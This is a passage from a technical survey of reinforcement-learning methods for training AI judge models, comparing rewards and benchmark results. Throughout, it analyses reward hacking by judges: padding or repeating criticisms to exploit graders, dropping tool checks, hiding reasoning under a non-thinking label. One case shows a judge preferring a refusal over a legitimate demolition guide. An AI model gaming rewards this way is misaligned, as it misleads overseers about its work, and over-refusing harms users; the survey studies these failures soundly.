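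The Qwen team's gains are larger. At 14B, its judge averaged 82.9 on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 76.8 for a judge trained the same way on verdicts alone. At 30B, the averages were 84.6 and 80.3. Most of the gain at 30B came from JudgeBench, where the score rose from 75.7 to 82.0, or 22 more correct pairs out of 350. The scores by subject imply that 12 of the 22 were knowledge questions and 8 were code. Mathematics scores didn't improve on either benchmark, perhaps because judges already learn to check calculations when rewarded for verdicts alone.

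Rationale consistency, or how well a judge's reasons cover the points human annotators made, had fallen under the verdict reward. With the combined reward, it rose from 0.2505 to 0.3718 on HelpSteer3, but only from 0.2385 to 0.2526 on the creative-writing pairs, which other annotators had labelled. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to write.

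One-sided praise, which made up 62% of the reasons after training on verdicts alone, fell to 0.05%, partly because the checklists contain only faults, so praise alone earns no reward.

Li and colleagues reran both methods while developing their own, EnGRICH, and found much less benefit. These are averages over seven benchmarks:

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
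| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| Qwen team's method | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

The comparison puts the Qwen team's method at a disadvantage, because it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human reasons, while the others had 60,000. It still nearly matched the verdict reward with a fifth of the data, which is a respectable result. RM-NLHF used all the pairs, so a smaller dataset doesn't explain its shortfall.

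In EnGRICH, a second model lists what a good critique of each pair should cover, and a frozen checker marks each item as matched, missing or misstated. When every critique in a group reaches the wrong verdict, the judge also rewrites one of them using these marks. On Gemma3-12B, removing the score for critiques lowered the average by about 2.2 points. Freezing the second model lowered it by 3.6 points, to below the result for the verdict reward. So EnGRICH, like RM-NLHF, benefits from a second model that keeps learning alongside the judge.

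### Listing more criticisms

The first version of RM-NLHF measured recall, the share of the human's arguments that the judge also made. The judge learned to write too many criticisms. Its training reward rose, but its benchmark scores fell.

Wang and colleagues switched from recall to F1 because a judge can raise its recall by listing more arguments, even bad ones. Suppose the human gave three decisive arguments. A judge that lists three arguments and matches one of the human's has a recall of 0.33. If it lists twelve and matches all three, its recall is 1, even if the other nine are trivial or false. The F1 of the long list is only $6/(3+12)=0.40$, which is too low for the bonus.

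Recall had looked like the better measure before training. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and all the human's points included, it agreed with 46 of 49 hand-made labels, the best result of any measure tested. The version chosen for training, which used F1, only decisive arguments and a cheaper grader, agreed with 42. The critiques in that test came from judges that had not been trained to maximize recall, so the test couldn't show how easy recall would be to exploit.

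F1 still allows padding. A judge that matches all three human arguments can list up to eight arguments in total and keep the bonus.

Average precision is more vulnerable to long lists, because adding reasons to the end can never lower it. If a judge matches three of the four Tips points in its first five reasons and the last one in its twelfth, that final match raises its score from 0.69 to 0.77. Binghai Wang and colleagues fixed the number of reasons when they tested their judges but not when they trained them, so we can't tell from their consistency scores whether the lists grew.

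Neither measure checks whether an unmatched reason is true. A judge loses no more reward for inventing a fault than for reporting a real one that the annotators overlooked, and it loses nothing if the invented fault comes at the end of a list scored by average precision. These rewards therefore give little protection against excessive doubt. The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 addresses that problem more directly by checking whether each reported fault exists.

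### Repeating the same criticism

F1 also failed when Zongqi Wang and colleagues trained for longer. Late in training, the judge began to repeat identical criticisms, and its outputs became excessively long. Its critique reward rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell.

Repetition shouldn't raise $F_1$ if the grader counts correctly. Suppose the human gave three arguments and the judge makes one of them three times. If the grader counts that argument once, $F_1=2/(3+1)=0.5$, just short of the bonus. But if it counts each copy as a separate match, $F_1=6/(3+3)=1$. The judge had presumably found critiques that the grader or MetaRM tended to score too highly.

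Although a wrong verdict earns no bonus, the judge can still increase its reward by giving up some accuracy to get the bonus more often, which could explain why accuracy fell. With $\lambda=0.5$, a judge that is right 80% of the time and gets the bonus on 40% of its right verdicts earns an average reward of $0.80\times1.20=0.96$. If repetition lowers its accuracy to 75% but raises the bonus rate to 90%, it earns $0.75\times1.45=1.09$.

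A smaller $\lambda$ would make this trade less attractive, but GRPO limits the benefit. As with JudgeLRM's confidence bonus, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the bonus's size when all eight verdicts in a group are right. EnGRICH subtracts the group's average without this division, so a small bonus has only a small effect.

Wang and colleagues changed the grader's instructions instead. The grader now checks for repeated points first and gives the critique an F1 of 0 if it finds any. MetaRM can then learn from these scores that repetition loses the bonus. The fix targets only this exploit, and a judge that rewords the same point each time might still avoid the penalty.

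Such rewards don't always inflate critiques. EnGRICH's score, like recall, ignores extra points in a critique, and its critiques still stayed about as long as those of the other judges. But EnGRICH was trained for only one pass over the data, which may have been too short for inflation to appear. In RM-NLHF, the repetition appeared only in the later stages of training.

### Good reasons, wrong verdict

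When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. In the Tips example, a list of reasons that scores 0.69 gets a reward of 0.69 whether the judge chooses A or B, so training does nothing to keep the verdict consistent with the reasons. Multiplying the score by verdict correctness solves this, because the same list then gets 0.69 with B, the correct verdict, and 0 with A.

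RM-NLHF also did worse when a judge could earn the bonus despite a wrong verdict. Its average was 0.6282, which is 0.6 percentage points below the recalculated average for the full method, and its critique score stopped improving late in training. Relying entirely on MetaRM's predictions, without checking the verdict against the label, made almost no difference for a 7B Qwen judge but lowered an 8B Llama judge's score on RewardBench 2 from 52.0% to 35.6%.

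### The cost of human reasons

Grading critiques and running MetaRM lengthened each RM-NLHF training step from 156 to 196 seconds at 7B and from 655 to 766 seconds at 32B when the grading overlapped with the writing of critiques. Without the overlap, the steps took 289 and 874 seconds.

The human reasons are harder to scale. Both Wang papers list the need for high-quality annotations as a limitation, and Zongqi Wang and colleagues add that reasons collected from one population may not suit another's preferences.

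Lai and colleagues' method, R-Align, relied less on human reasons because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for both training and testing. The judge received a reward of 1 if its verdict was right and its reasons covered the key points, and 0 otherwise. With the 14B judge, 29.2% of right verdicts on HelpSteer3 had mismatched reasons, compared with 46.9% after training on verdicts alone. Accuracy was only 0.8 points higher, at 76.3%. Gemini 3 Pro also graded the results, so the judge may have learned to argue like Gemini more than to judge better.

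Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, check one criterion at a time. Their judge writes its own criteria, says which answer is better on each, and then gives an overall verdict. A second model, trained on a large Qwen model's evaluations and then frozen, sees the two answers and a single criterion. It doesn't know the judge's overall verdict, so it can't simply agree with it. The main part of the reward is

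$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{overall verdict right}]+\text{share of criteria on which the two models agree}$$

On HelpSteer3, the judge's accuracy on criteria that matched human ones was 65.75%, compared with 54.28% under a verdict reward, and its overall accuracy was 76.68%, compared with 74.93%. Freezing the second model did no obvious harm here, perhaps because it is asked the same question throughout training. MetaRM, by contrast, has to grade whole critiques, whose style changes as the judge learns.

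A judge that chooses its own criteria could pick ones that are easy to agree on, such as which answer is longer. To counter this, Chen and colleagues add a training term that pulls the judge toward criteria from a reference rubric. Without that term, accuracy on the matched criteria stayed fairly high at 63.37%, but the judge's criteria overall agreed less with human criteria, falling from 35.25% to 28.76%.

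### Critiques that help a solver

A critique can also prove its worth by helping someone fix a mistake. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, trained a judge of mathematics solutions on this principle, with no human reasons at all. The judge writes a critique, a verdict and suggestions, and a solver then uses the suggestions to write eight new solutions. The reward is

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{verdict right}]+\lambda\,\frac{\text{correct new solutions}}{8}$$

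The second term applies only when the original solution was wrong and the judge rejected it. With $\lambda=1$, a correct rejection that leads to three correct revisions earns 1.375, while correctly accepting a sound solution earns 1.

This difference can give the judge an incentive to reject a solution that is probably right. Suppose it estimates that a solution has a 55% chance of being right, and that half the revisions would succeed if the solution is wrong. Accepting yields an average reward of 0.55, while rejecting yields $0.45\times1.5=0.675$. The incentive is weaker on hard problems, where few revisions succeed. The reward also favors a judge that works out the answer and gives it to the solver. Tang and colleagues filtered such leaks out of the warm-up examples, but the reward doesn't penalize them.

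To save compute, Tang and colleagues rewarded verdicts alone for 600 steps and added the second term for the last 300. They also trained a version that received only the verdict reward in both stages. The figures show how often the solver was right after one round of critique and revision, with judge and solver both built on Qwen2.5-14B:

| Judge's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
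|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward, first stage | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdict reward, both stages | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Refinement reward in second stage | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The refinement reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points to what the verdict reward achieved in the same two stages. The verdict reward alone accounts for roughly three-quarters or more of the improvement since the warm-up.

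The critiques grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 for this judge, and from 3,000 to 8,000 for one built on a distilled reasoning model. Tang and colleagues see this as a sign of more detailed checking. On ProcessBench, which also penalizes rejecting sound solutions, the first judge scored 68.0, compared with 49.7 for its starting model. So at least some of the extra length may have been useful, and any tendency to reject sound solutions can't have been severe. The length figures cover both stages, so they don't show which reward caused the growth.

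The judge learned to locate errors without any labels for individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this kind of result by arguing that rewarding the verdict already selects for careful checking if a judge can only reach the right verdict by tracking which steps are valid. That condition is more likely to hold when judging a long proof than when comparing two advertisements, where a judge can pick the better one by trusting its heading.

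## Can training keep critiques short without harming the judge?

Pi and colleagues stopped MR. Judge's runaway outputs by adding a cutoff to the reward. Any output longer than a maximum length $L$ now earns nothing:

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the output is longer than } L\\ 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}}+0.1\,R_{\text{format}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A limit of 1,024 tokens worked best. With it, the rewards for correct choices and correct formatting climbed steadily on held-out questions. The researchers plot these curves but don't compare finished judges trained with and without the limit. The limit clearly fixed the training, but it may still have reduced accuracy somewhat. They don't address how to shorten the output without harming the judgment, leaving that to future work.

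Below the limit, length doesn't affect the reward, so a correct choice earns 1 whether the critique runs to 200 tokens or 1,000. By contrast, a penalty on every token would always favor the shorter critique. Rewarding closeness to a target length would also lengthen critiques of easy pairs, and JudgeLRM's bonus for longer reasoning gives little reason to want that.

A correct choice just over the limit, at 1,025 tokens, gets a reward of 0, while a wrong choice in a short, well-formatted output gets 0.1. If a judge needs 1,500 tokens to compare two answers properly, it gets no reward for doing so, whereas a short, well-formatted guess gets $0.9\times0.5+0.1=0.55$ on average.

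### When a guess pays better than a critique

A penalty on every token can have the same effect at any length. Suppose a judge earns 1 for a right verdict and loses 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens it writes. These numbers are invented, and the guess is one word long, so its penalty is negligible:

| Pair | Guess is right | Critique is right | Length of critique | Reward for guessing | Reward for critique |
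|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | 400 tokens | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Hard | 55% | 80% | 1,000 tokens | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Very hard | 50% | 65% | 3,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The length penalty removes critiques from easy pairs, as intended, and keeps them on moderately hard ones. But it also removes them from very hard pairs, where they would have raised accuracy by 15 points. The penalty preserves a critique only if the gain in accuracy per 1,000 tokens exceeds the penalty, and that gain can be small either because the pair is easy or because it needs a long critique.

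A smaller length penalty doesn't fully solve this, because GRPO can magnify a small difference in reward, as it can with JudgeLRM's confidence bonus. When every critique of an easy pair reaches the right verdict, their rewards differ only because of length. Easy pairs can therefore train the judge toward brevity as strongly as they would under a larger penalty, and the judge may then write shorter critiques of harder pairs too.

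A judge may stop checking programs thoroughly even without a length penalty. *Beyond the Verdict* describes a test run in which a code judge was rewarded only for its verdicts, and 85% of the training programs were faulty. The judge went from using its tools 4.9 times per program to less than once. Its training reward rose, but its accuracy on held-out programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The researchers then made most of the reward for rejecting a program depend on supplying a counterexample, an input that makes the program fail.

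Their length penalty is also more selective than a charge on every token. It subtracts 0.6 from an attempt only if three conditions hold:

- The attempt earned at least 0.9.
- It was longer than about three-quarters of the group's top-scoring attempts.
- At least a quarter of the group shared the top reward.

A long, successful critique still earns a reward of at least 0.3, which is more than the maximum of 0.2 for rejecting a faulty program without a working counterexample. The length penalty doesn't apply to rare successes on difficult programs. But the judge found fewer counterexamples when the penalty applied throughout training, so the researchers switched it on and off in phases.

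### Writing a critique only when unsure

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) confirms that reasoning helps judges most when they have something to check, and adds that it can make their judgments worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. These findings suggest letting the judge skip the critique on some pairs instead of shortening every critique.

*Ada-RS* (2026) notes that training a model to choose whether to think often needs careful tuning to keep it from always thinking or never thinking. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes another problem: a model that gets a higher reward for correct answers without thinking labels its output as non-thinking but reasons anyway. Both papers concern general models, but a judge trained with the same rewards could behave the same way.

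The Fast-Slow Thinking reward model and CAMEL avoid these problems by not training the model to choose whether to continue. Each first gives a quick verdict of one token, A or B, which leaves no room for hidden reasoning. Whether it continues then depends on a fixed rule applied to the token probabilities.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* first fine-tuned Qwen3 models to give quick verdicts by putting a high probability on the right letter. It then used GRPO to train the critiques, which the models write when the word "tie" follows the prompt. The paper reports that this second stage changed the accuracy of the quick verdicts by less than a point. The first stage also made the critiques more useful. With a critique for every pair, the 8B judge scored 88.2 on RM-Bench when trained with both stages and 83.4 without the first.

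The rule for continuing uses two measures of confidence. One is the gap between the probabilities of A and B, with a threshold of 0.642 for the 8B judge, which is roughly an 82% to 18% split. The other is how low the model's probabilities are for the 20 most probable tokens other than A and B. Each threshold is the average value on training pairs where the quick verdict was correct.

Under the rule as printed, the judge writes a critique only when both measures are low. That would save more tokens than using either measure alone, but the reported savings on RewardBench are smaller, at 39.1% compared with 57.7% and 42.9% for the single measures. The judge probably wrote a critique whenever either measure was low.

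In *CAMEL*, the judge decides whether to write a critique using a single measure, the absolute value of $\log\big(P(A)/P(B)\big)$. The default threshold is 5, so the judge skips the critique only if it finds one letter at least about 150 times as likely as the other. Otherwise it reconsiders the pair in writing and gives a final verdict.

CAMEL's training is meant to stop the judge from just defending its first verdict. Each training pair appears twice, once with A filled in as the first verdict and once with B. The judge earns +1 for a correct final verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and training adjusts only what it writes after the filled-in verdict. Because the filled-in verdict is wrong half the time, a judge that always repeats it averages 0. The best strategy is to ignore it, which guards against anchoring but also discards the information in a real first verdict.

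The table compares an 8B Fast-Slow judge with the 14B CAMEL judge. *CAMEL* doesn't report the judge's output length when it always writes a critique, so the savings for CAMEL are minimums, calculated from a stricter threshold at which the judge still skipped some critiques.

| Judge and benchmark | Quick verdict only | Critique when unsure | Critique always | Tokens saved by skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
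| Fast-Slow, RewardBench | 87.5 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 39.1% |
| Fast-Slow, RM-Bench | 80.3 | 87.9 | 88.2 | 22.3% |
| Fast-Slow, JudgeBench | 65.1 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 6.2% |
| CAMEL, RewardBench | 90.5 | 92.4 | 92.8 | at least 47% |
| CAMEL, RM-Bench | 74.8 | 81.9 | 84.2 | at least 36% |
| CAMEL, JudgeBench | 65.2 | 69.1 | 71.6 | at least 24% |

The Fast-Slow judge's score barely drops, largely because it skipped the critique on only 8.4% of JudgeBench judgments, while CAMEL skipped it on 33.9%. When the researchers varied the threshold, CAMEL's scores at the default setting differed from the ones above by 1.8 to 3.0 points, so its losses of 2 to 3 points are uncertain.

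The Fast-Slow results also give a rough measure of harmful overthinking. On RM-Bench, the quick verdict was right and the verdict after a critique was wrong in 4.2% of cases, and the reverse happened in 12.0%. Corrections were therefore almost three times as common as new errors, though some changes in both directions are random variation. The paper's counts for the other two benchmarks conflict with its table of routing errors. If that table is right, critiques changed about 3% of verdicts from right to wrong on RewardBench and 12% on JudgeBench.

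In *CAMEL*, the researchers also used GRPO to train a judge that was told to give only a verdict, with no critique. It scored 83.5 on RM-Bench, higher than CAMEL with selective critiques. When they let it write critiques at test time, it averaged 82.7 over the three benchmarks, 0.2 points below CAMEL with a critique for every pair. The paper calls the filled-in verdicts crucial, but these results suggest that they added little.

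This fits the earlier DirectJudge results, in which a trained judge seemed to need less written reasoning. I would be careful with the RM-Bench figure, though, because the same model scored 72.7 before GRPO, and a gain of almost 11 points is large for a judge that writes one word. On JudgeBench, the judge scored 62.9 without critiques and 74.2 with them.

### Judging fewer aspects

A judge could also write a full critique but focus it on what matters most. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, trained a judge called Branch-and-Rethink to do this. In its first turn, the judge picks one to three aspects from a list that includes factual accuracy, logic and safety, and notes each answer's problems on those aspects. In its second turn, it rereads the answers with these notes, applies priorities such as correctness before presentation, and gives a verdict. GRPO training rewards both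 turns according to the final verdict and heavily penalizes breaking the format.

The 14B judge averaged 84.2 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The researchers also trained versions with parts removed:

| Version of the 14B judge | Average |
|---|---|
| Picks aspects, then rereads with them in mind | 84.2 |
| Both steps in a single turn | 83.3 |
| Two turns, but no choice of aspects | 82.5 |
| Picks aspects and decides without rereading | 81.7 |

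The best evidence that focus helps is the 1.7-point gap between the two versions with two turns. The version that did both steps in one turn also beat the one that reread without choosing aspects. But Jiao and colleagues don't report how long each version's critiques were, so longer critiques could explain part of the gain, especially the 2.5 points from rereading.

Length alone can't explain everything, because accuracy fell when the researchers trained versions of the judge with three and four turns. They suggest that these judges overthought and invented subtle errors when checking again. That would be excessive doubt, but the researchers didn't count invented errors, so the judges may have lost accuracy in some other way.

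Branch-and-Rethink also concentrates its text on fewer aspects. On code, it used over 75% of its tokens to assess whether the program works and computes correctly, while RRM-32B used about 25% to assess whether the program works. The comparison is uneven because the first figure covers two aspects and the second covers one. The prompt also guarantees some concentration by limiting Branch-and-Rethink to three aspects.

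The 8B judge took 9.5 seconds per pair, compared with 5.1 for a 7B RM-R1 judge, so focus didn't make it fast. Its critiques became much shorter only when the researchers removed the format checks. The judge then learned to skip the reasoning and write little more than the verdict, and its average score fell by only 0.9 points at 14B and 0.5 at 8B. It kept most of its accuracy on these benchmarks without the critique, as CAMEL's verdict-only judge did. Neither result is strong evidence about harder pairs, and Jiao and colleagues didn't test on JudgeBench.

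### What the shorter critiques lose

Skipping critiques is most harmful when a judge is confident and wrong. In one JudgeBench chemistry question, the two answers differ only in the last step, which is taking a fourth root. CAMEL chose the wrong answer with a confidence of 7.5, well above the threshold for skipping the critique. When the researchers made it write a critique anyway, it recalculated the root and switched to the correct answer.

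On RM-Bench, CAMEL made 877 confident errors, and writing a critique would have corrected 385 of them. The Fast-Slow judge's accuracy fell most on RM-Bench's code pairs, from 75.8 to 74.5. A judge's average accuracy can therefore fall only slightly while its accuracy on the pairs that need checking falls more.

The papers on MR. Judge, the Fast-Slow model, CAMEL and Branch-and-Rethink measure whether verdicts are accurate, but not whether the critiques give good reasons. *Beyond the Verdict* comes closest to testing the quality of critiques, because its judge gives counterexamples that a program can check, and these became rarer under a constant length penalty. But the researchers didn't grade the judge's written diagnoses, so we don't know whether the explanations got worse.

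Skipping the critique also leaves people with no reasoning to check. In one RewardBench prompt, a user asks how best to destroy an old building on their own property. CAMEL confidently ranked a refusal above a sensible guide covering permits, asbestos and professional demolition. Writing a critique didn't change the verdict, but it did show the reason, which was that wanting to "destroy" a building might be unethical.

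## Do trained judges generalize better than prompted reasoning models?

Instead of training a judge, a developer can prompt a general reasoning model to write a critique and a verdict. Papers on trained judges usually report that their judge beats some such model, but what this shows depends on which model it beats. A judge that beats the model it started from has learned something from its training. If it also beats a reasoning model of the same size, training on judgments has helped it more than general training in reasoning would have. If it beats a much larger model, it may offer better judgments for less computation.

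A trained judge can outperform some models and still trail others. J1-70B scores 60.0 on JudgeBench, which is 11.4 points above its starting model and 14.0 above a reasoning model of the same size, but 8.9 below DeepSeek-R1.

### J1 and its rivals

The same-size rival in this table is J1's own starting model after distillation from R1, with no training as a judge.

| Benchmark | Llama 70B, before training | Distilled from R1, 70B | J1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
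|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 65.9 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| PPE Correctness | 65.7 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 76.5 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 86.9 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 80.8 | 82.7 | 88.6 |
| JudgeBench (both orders) | 48.6 | 46.0 | 60.0 | 68.9 |
| FollowBenchEval (both orders) | 52.2 | 54.6 | 69.3 | 71.7 |

J1 beats its starting model on every benchmark, though by only 0.4 points on human preferences. It leads the distilled model by about 14 points on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs about following several constraints at once, and by 0.2 to 6.4 points on the other four benchmarks. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are also the only two on which Whitehouse and colleagues required the right verdict with the answers in both orders. J1 saw its training pairs in both orders, while the distilled model had no training in consistency. Some of J1's lead may therefore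 come from giving the same verdict in both orders rather than from being better at telling good answers from bad.

Qian and colleagues tested the same distilled model for *JudgePanel*, and their results support this. On JudgeBench, the model scored 67.1% on ordinary accuracy and 53.0% when it had to be right with the two responses in both orders. J1 scored 70.8% and 60.0%, leads of about 4 and 7 points. The comparison is rough because Qian and colleagues used 620 pairs and Whitehouse and colleagues used 350.

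The second test also casts doubt on some of the other gaps. The distilled model scored 89.9 on RewardBench and 85.2 on RM-Bench, compared with 86.9 and 80.8 in the J1 experiments. With the higher scores, J1's lead would shrink to 3.4 points on RewardBench, and J1 would fall behind on RM-Bench. Part of the difference may come from the 4,096-token limit that Whitehouse and colleagues set on outputs. That is plenty for J1's critiques of about 500 tokens, but perhaps not for a model that learned to reason from R1. Qian and colleagues report accuracy on the outputs they could parse, so unfinished critiques may not have lowered the model's score.

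J1 beats the full DeepSeek-R1 only on RewardBench. It does better there on hard chat (90.1 to 83.6) and safety (91.9 to 86.4), while R1 is better on mathematics and code (97.4 to 94.9). R1 leads by 1.7 points on PPE's 10,200 human preferences, which is evidence against Whitehouse and colleagues' conclusion that J1 is superior on tasks whose answers can't be verified. RewardBench also favors J1 because the researchers used it to choose their final model and because many of its hard chat pairs resemble J1's synthetic training pairs.

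R1 uses less computation than its size suggests, because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a fraction of its 671 billion parameters for each token. A fair comparison would measure the computation per verdict, including the computation used to generate the critique.

### JudgeLRM away from its training data

JudgeLRM-7B came closer to R1 on the human-labelled PandaLM test. It beat R1 on F1, 75.05 to 72.48, but agreed with the human labels slightly less often, 78.28% to 78.67%, a difference of four verdicts in about 1,000 test pairs. When Chen and colleagues left out the ties, which count heavily in F1, JudgeLRM led on every measure. The two models seem about equal on this test, which is impressive given that JudgeLRM has about 1% of R1's parameters.

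PandaLM also shows how reinforcement learning compares with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The training labels came from GPT-4, as did the labels in JudgeLM's own test set. These figures are percentage agreement with the labels:

| Judge | JudgeLM (GPT-4's labels) | PandaLM (human labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| Fine-tuned 3B | 83.6 | 70.6 |
| JudgeLRM 3B | 83.7 | 77.7 |
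| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 76.9 | 64.0 |
| Fine-tuned 7B | 82.0 | 73.6 |
| JudgeLRM 7B | 83.7 | 78.3 |

On JudgeLM, the familiar test, reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning by 0.1 points at 3B and 1.7 at 7B. On PandaLM, it won by 7.1 and 4.7 points. The JudgeLM results alone would make the two methods look nearly equal. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the related problem that evaluation becomes circular when the same family of judges supplies both the training reward and the final test.

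The good result on PandaLM didn't carry over to harder benchmarks. When Qian and colleagues tested JudgeLRM-7B, it scored below its own starting model on three of four:

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.7 | 78.8 | 65.7 | 38.1 | 11.0 |
| JudgeLRM 7B | 55.8 | 76.3 | 66.5 | 37.8 | 12.2 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B | 63.4 | 89.2 | 75.3 | 40.3 | 6.2 |
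| Think-J 32B | 63.7 | 90.5 | 79.8 | 40.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.1 | 84.5 | 73.6 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 65.8 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 40.5 | 5.8 |
| Distilled from R1, 70B | 67.1 | 89.9 | 85.2 | 42.9 | 3.8 |
| JudgePanel 14B | 74.5 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 45.6 | 2.0 |

The differences between JudgeLRM and Qwen2.5-7B are small, so it is safer to say that the training didn't help than that it did harm. PandaLM may be much closer than JudgeBench to what JudgeLRM learned. In the American history example that Chen and colleagues print, one answer repeats the same few sentences about a "tumultuous" past and the other lists dated events. JudgeBench's pairs, by contrast, require the judge to work out which answer is correct.

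### What JudgePanel's ranking shows

Qian and colleagues conclude that specialized judges do not consistently beat general models. Apart from the two versions of their own judge, the highest-ranked model was the distilled 70B model, which was not trained as a judge. But several of the judges ranked below it are much smaller, and the specialized group includes a scalar reward model and judges trained only by imitation. The 7B CompassJudger-2 did far better than Qwen2.5-7B, but it had learned from a 72B model's critiques.

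The researchers also conclude that reinforcement learning is not enough unless the model first learns to imitate good examples. The evidence for this is weak, because the two JudgeLRM models were the only judges they tested that had skipped the imitation stage. J1 skipped it too, but it isn't in the ranking because its makers hadn't released it.

Trained judges again did relatively well on RewardBench, where three of them scored slightly above the distilled 70B model. Of the specialized judges, only JudgePanel beat that model on any other benchmark. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* offers the explanation that RewardBench scores are close to the ceiling and that the benchmark's design favors reward models trained on preferences generated by GPT-4. A high RewardBench score is therefore weak evidence that a judge will do well elsewhere.

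Every score in the PPE column is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, probably because of ties. Whitehouse and colleagues used 10,200 of PPE's human preferences, while Qian and colleagues used 16,038. If the additional pairs are ties and Llama-3.3-70B never calls a tie, its 65.9% in the J1 experiments would fall to about 42%, close to the 41.7% in the table. JudgePanel learned from discussions that could end in a tie, so part of its lead on PPE may come from being able to call ties.

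The distilled 70B model leads Skywork-Critic on JudgeBench and PPE when only one response order is scored. When the verdict must be right in both orders, Skywork-Critic narrowly overtakes it, 54.7 to 53.0 on JudgeBench and 35.1 to 34.7 on PPE. The distilled model keeps a large lead on RM-Bench, 79.1 to 65.5.

JudgePanel is the strongest evidence for training in this comparison. At 14B, it beat the distilled 70B model by 7.4 points on JudgeBench. It started from Qwen3-14B, which scored 86.2 on RewardBench and 72.3 on RM-Bench. Most of the improvement on these two benchmarks came from imitating discussions among larger models, which added 3.3 and 11.5 points. Reinforcement learning then added 1.8 and 3.8. The starting scores may be low for a prompted reasoning model, since an 8B model distilled from R1 scored 75.0 on RM-Bench. If Qwen3-14B ran with its thinking mode off, some of JudgePanel's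 gain is the ordinary benefit of reasoning.

### Newer benchmarks

A model may have seen an old benchmark during its general training, which would raise its score without making it a better judge. Zongqi Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing recent benchmarks. They tested the RM-R1 and RRM judges alongside the distilled Qwen models they started from, so the starting model and the same-size reasoning model are the same here. These are averages over seven sets:

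| Model | 7B | 32B | Larger or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from R1, no judge training | 52.1 | 66.7 | |
| RRM | 59.0 | 70.1 | |
| RM-R1 | 57.6 | 70.4 | |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4 (recalculated) | 73.0 | |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | | | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | 72.3 |
| o3 | | | 73.4 |
| GPT-5 | | | 74.6 |

Judge training helped, especially for the smaller models. At 32B, RM-R1 gained 3.7 points and RRM gained 3.4, which put them level with R1 but about 4 points behind GPT-5. RM-NLHF, whose reward also covers the critique, came within 1.6 points of GPT-5. It had an advantage on one of the seven sets, HelpSteer3, because it had trained on pairs from the same collection.

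The gains varied widely between benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, RM-R1 gained 11.1 points and RRM 11.9. Without RewardBench 2, RM-R1's average gain would be 2.4 points. On two other benchmarks, WQ_Arena and WPB, both judges scored slightly lower than the model they started from. The untrained 32B model scored 63.9 on WPB, the highest of any model in the comparison, while GPT-5 scored 59.4.

Choosing recent benchmarks protects the comparison between a trained judge and its starting model from contamination, because both have the same general training. It protects less against contamination in the commercial models. For example, the GPT-5 version tested dates from August 2025, after some of the benchmarks had come out.

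### From one image to two

All of these tests ask a judge to do roughly what it did in training. A more demanding test changes the form of the task. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer yes or no about a single image, for example whether it is safe or matches its caption. They then showed it two images and asked which was better. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts:

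| Judge | Safety, one image | Safety, two images | Match with caption, two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.78 | 73.07 | 59.41 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.49 | 49.40 | 55.82 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.22 | 82.23 | 60.59 |

Fine-tuning worked best on the familiar task. With two images, the fine-tuned judge did no better than guessing, while the judge trained with GRPO kept most of its gains. Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made its judge depend on the format of the training examples, and that reinforcement learning taught the GRPO judge the standards behind the labels.

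The judge generalized much less well on captions. Reinforcement learning improved its scores by 3.7 and 9.9 points on two tests of whether a single image matches its caption, but by only 1.2 points when it had to compare two images. The judge may have learned a standard for safety that applies to any image, whereas deciding which of two images fits a caption better requires a finer distinction than a yes-or-no judgment.

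Fine-tuning also taught the model to produce the label, while reinforcement learning had it reason first. Reasoning can help a judge work out what a new task requires, so the reasoning itself, rather than the training method, may account for much of the difference. Fine-tuning a judge on written reasoning as well as labels could test this. The untrained model is an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so the experiment shows that the trained judge beats its starting model but doesn't test whether it beats a prompted reasoning model.

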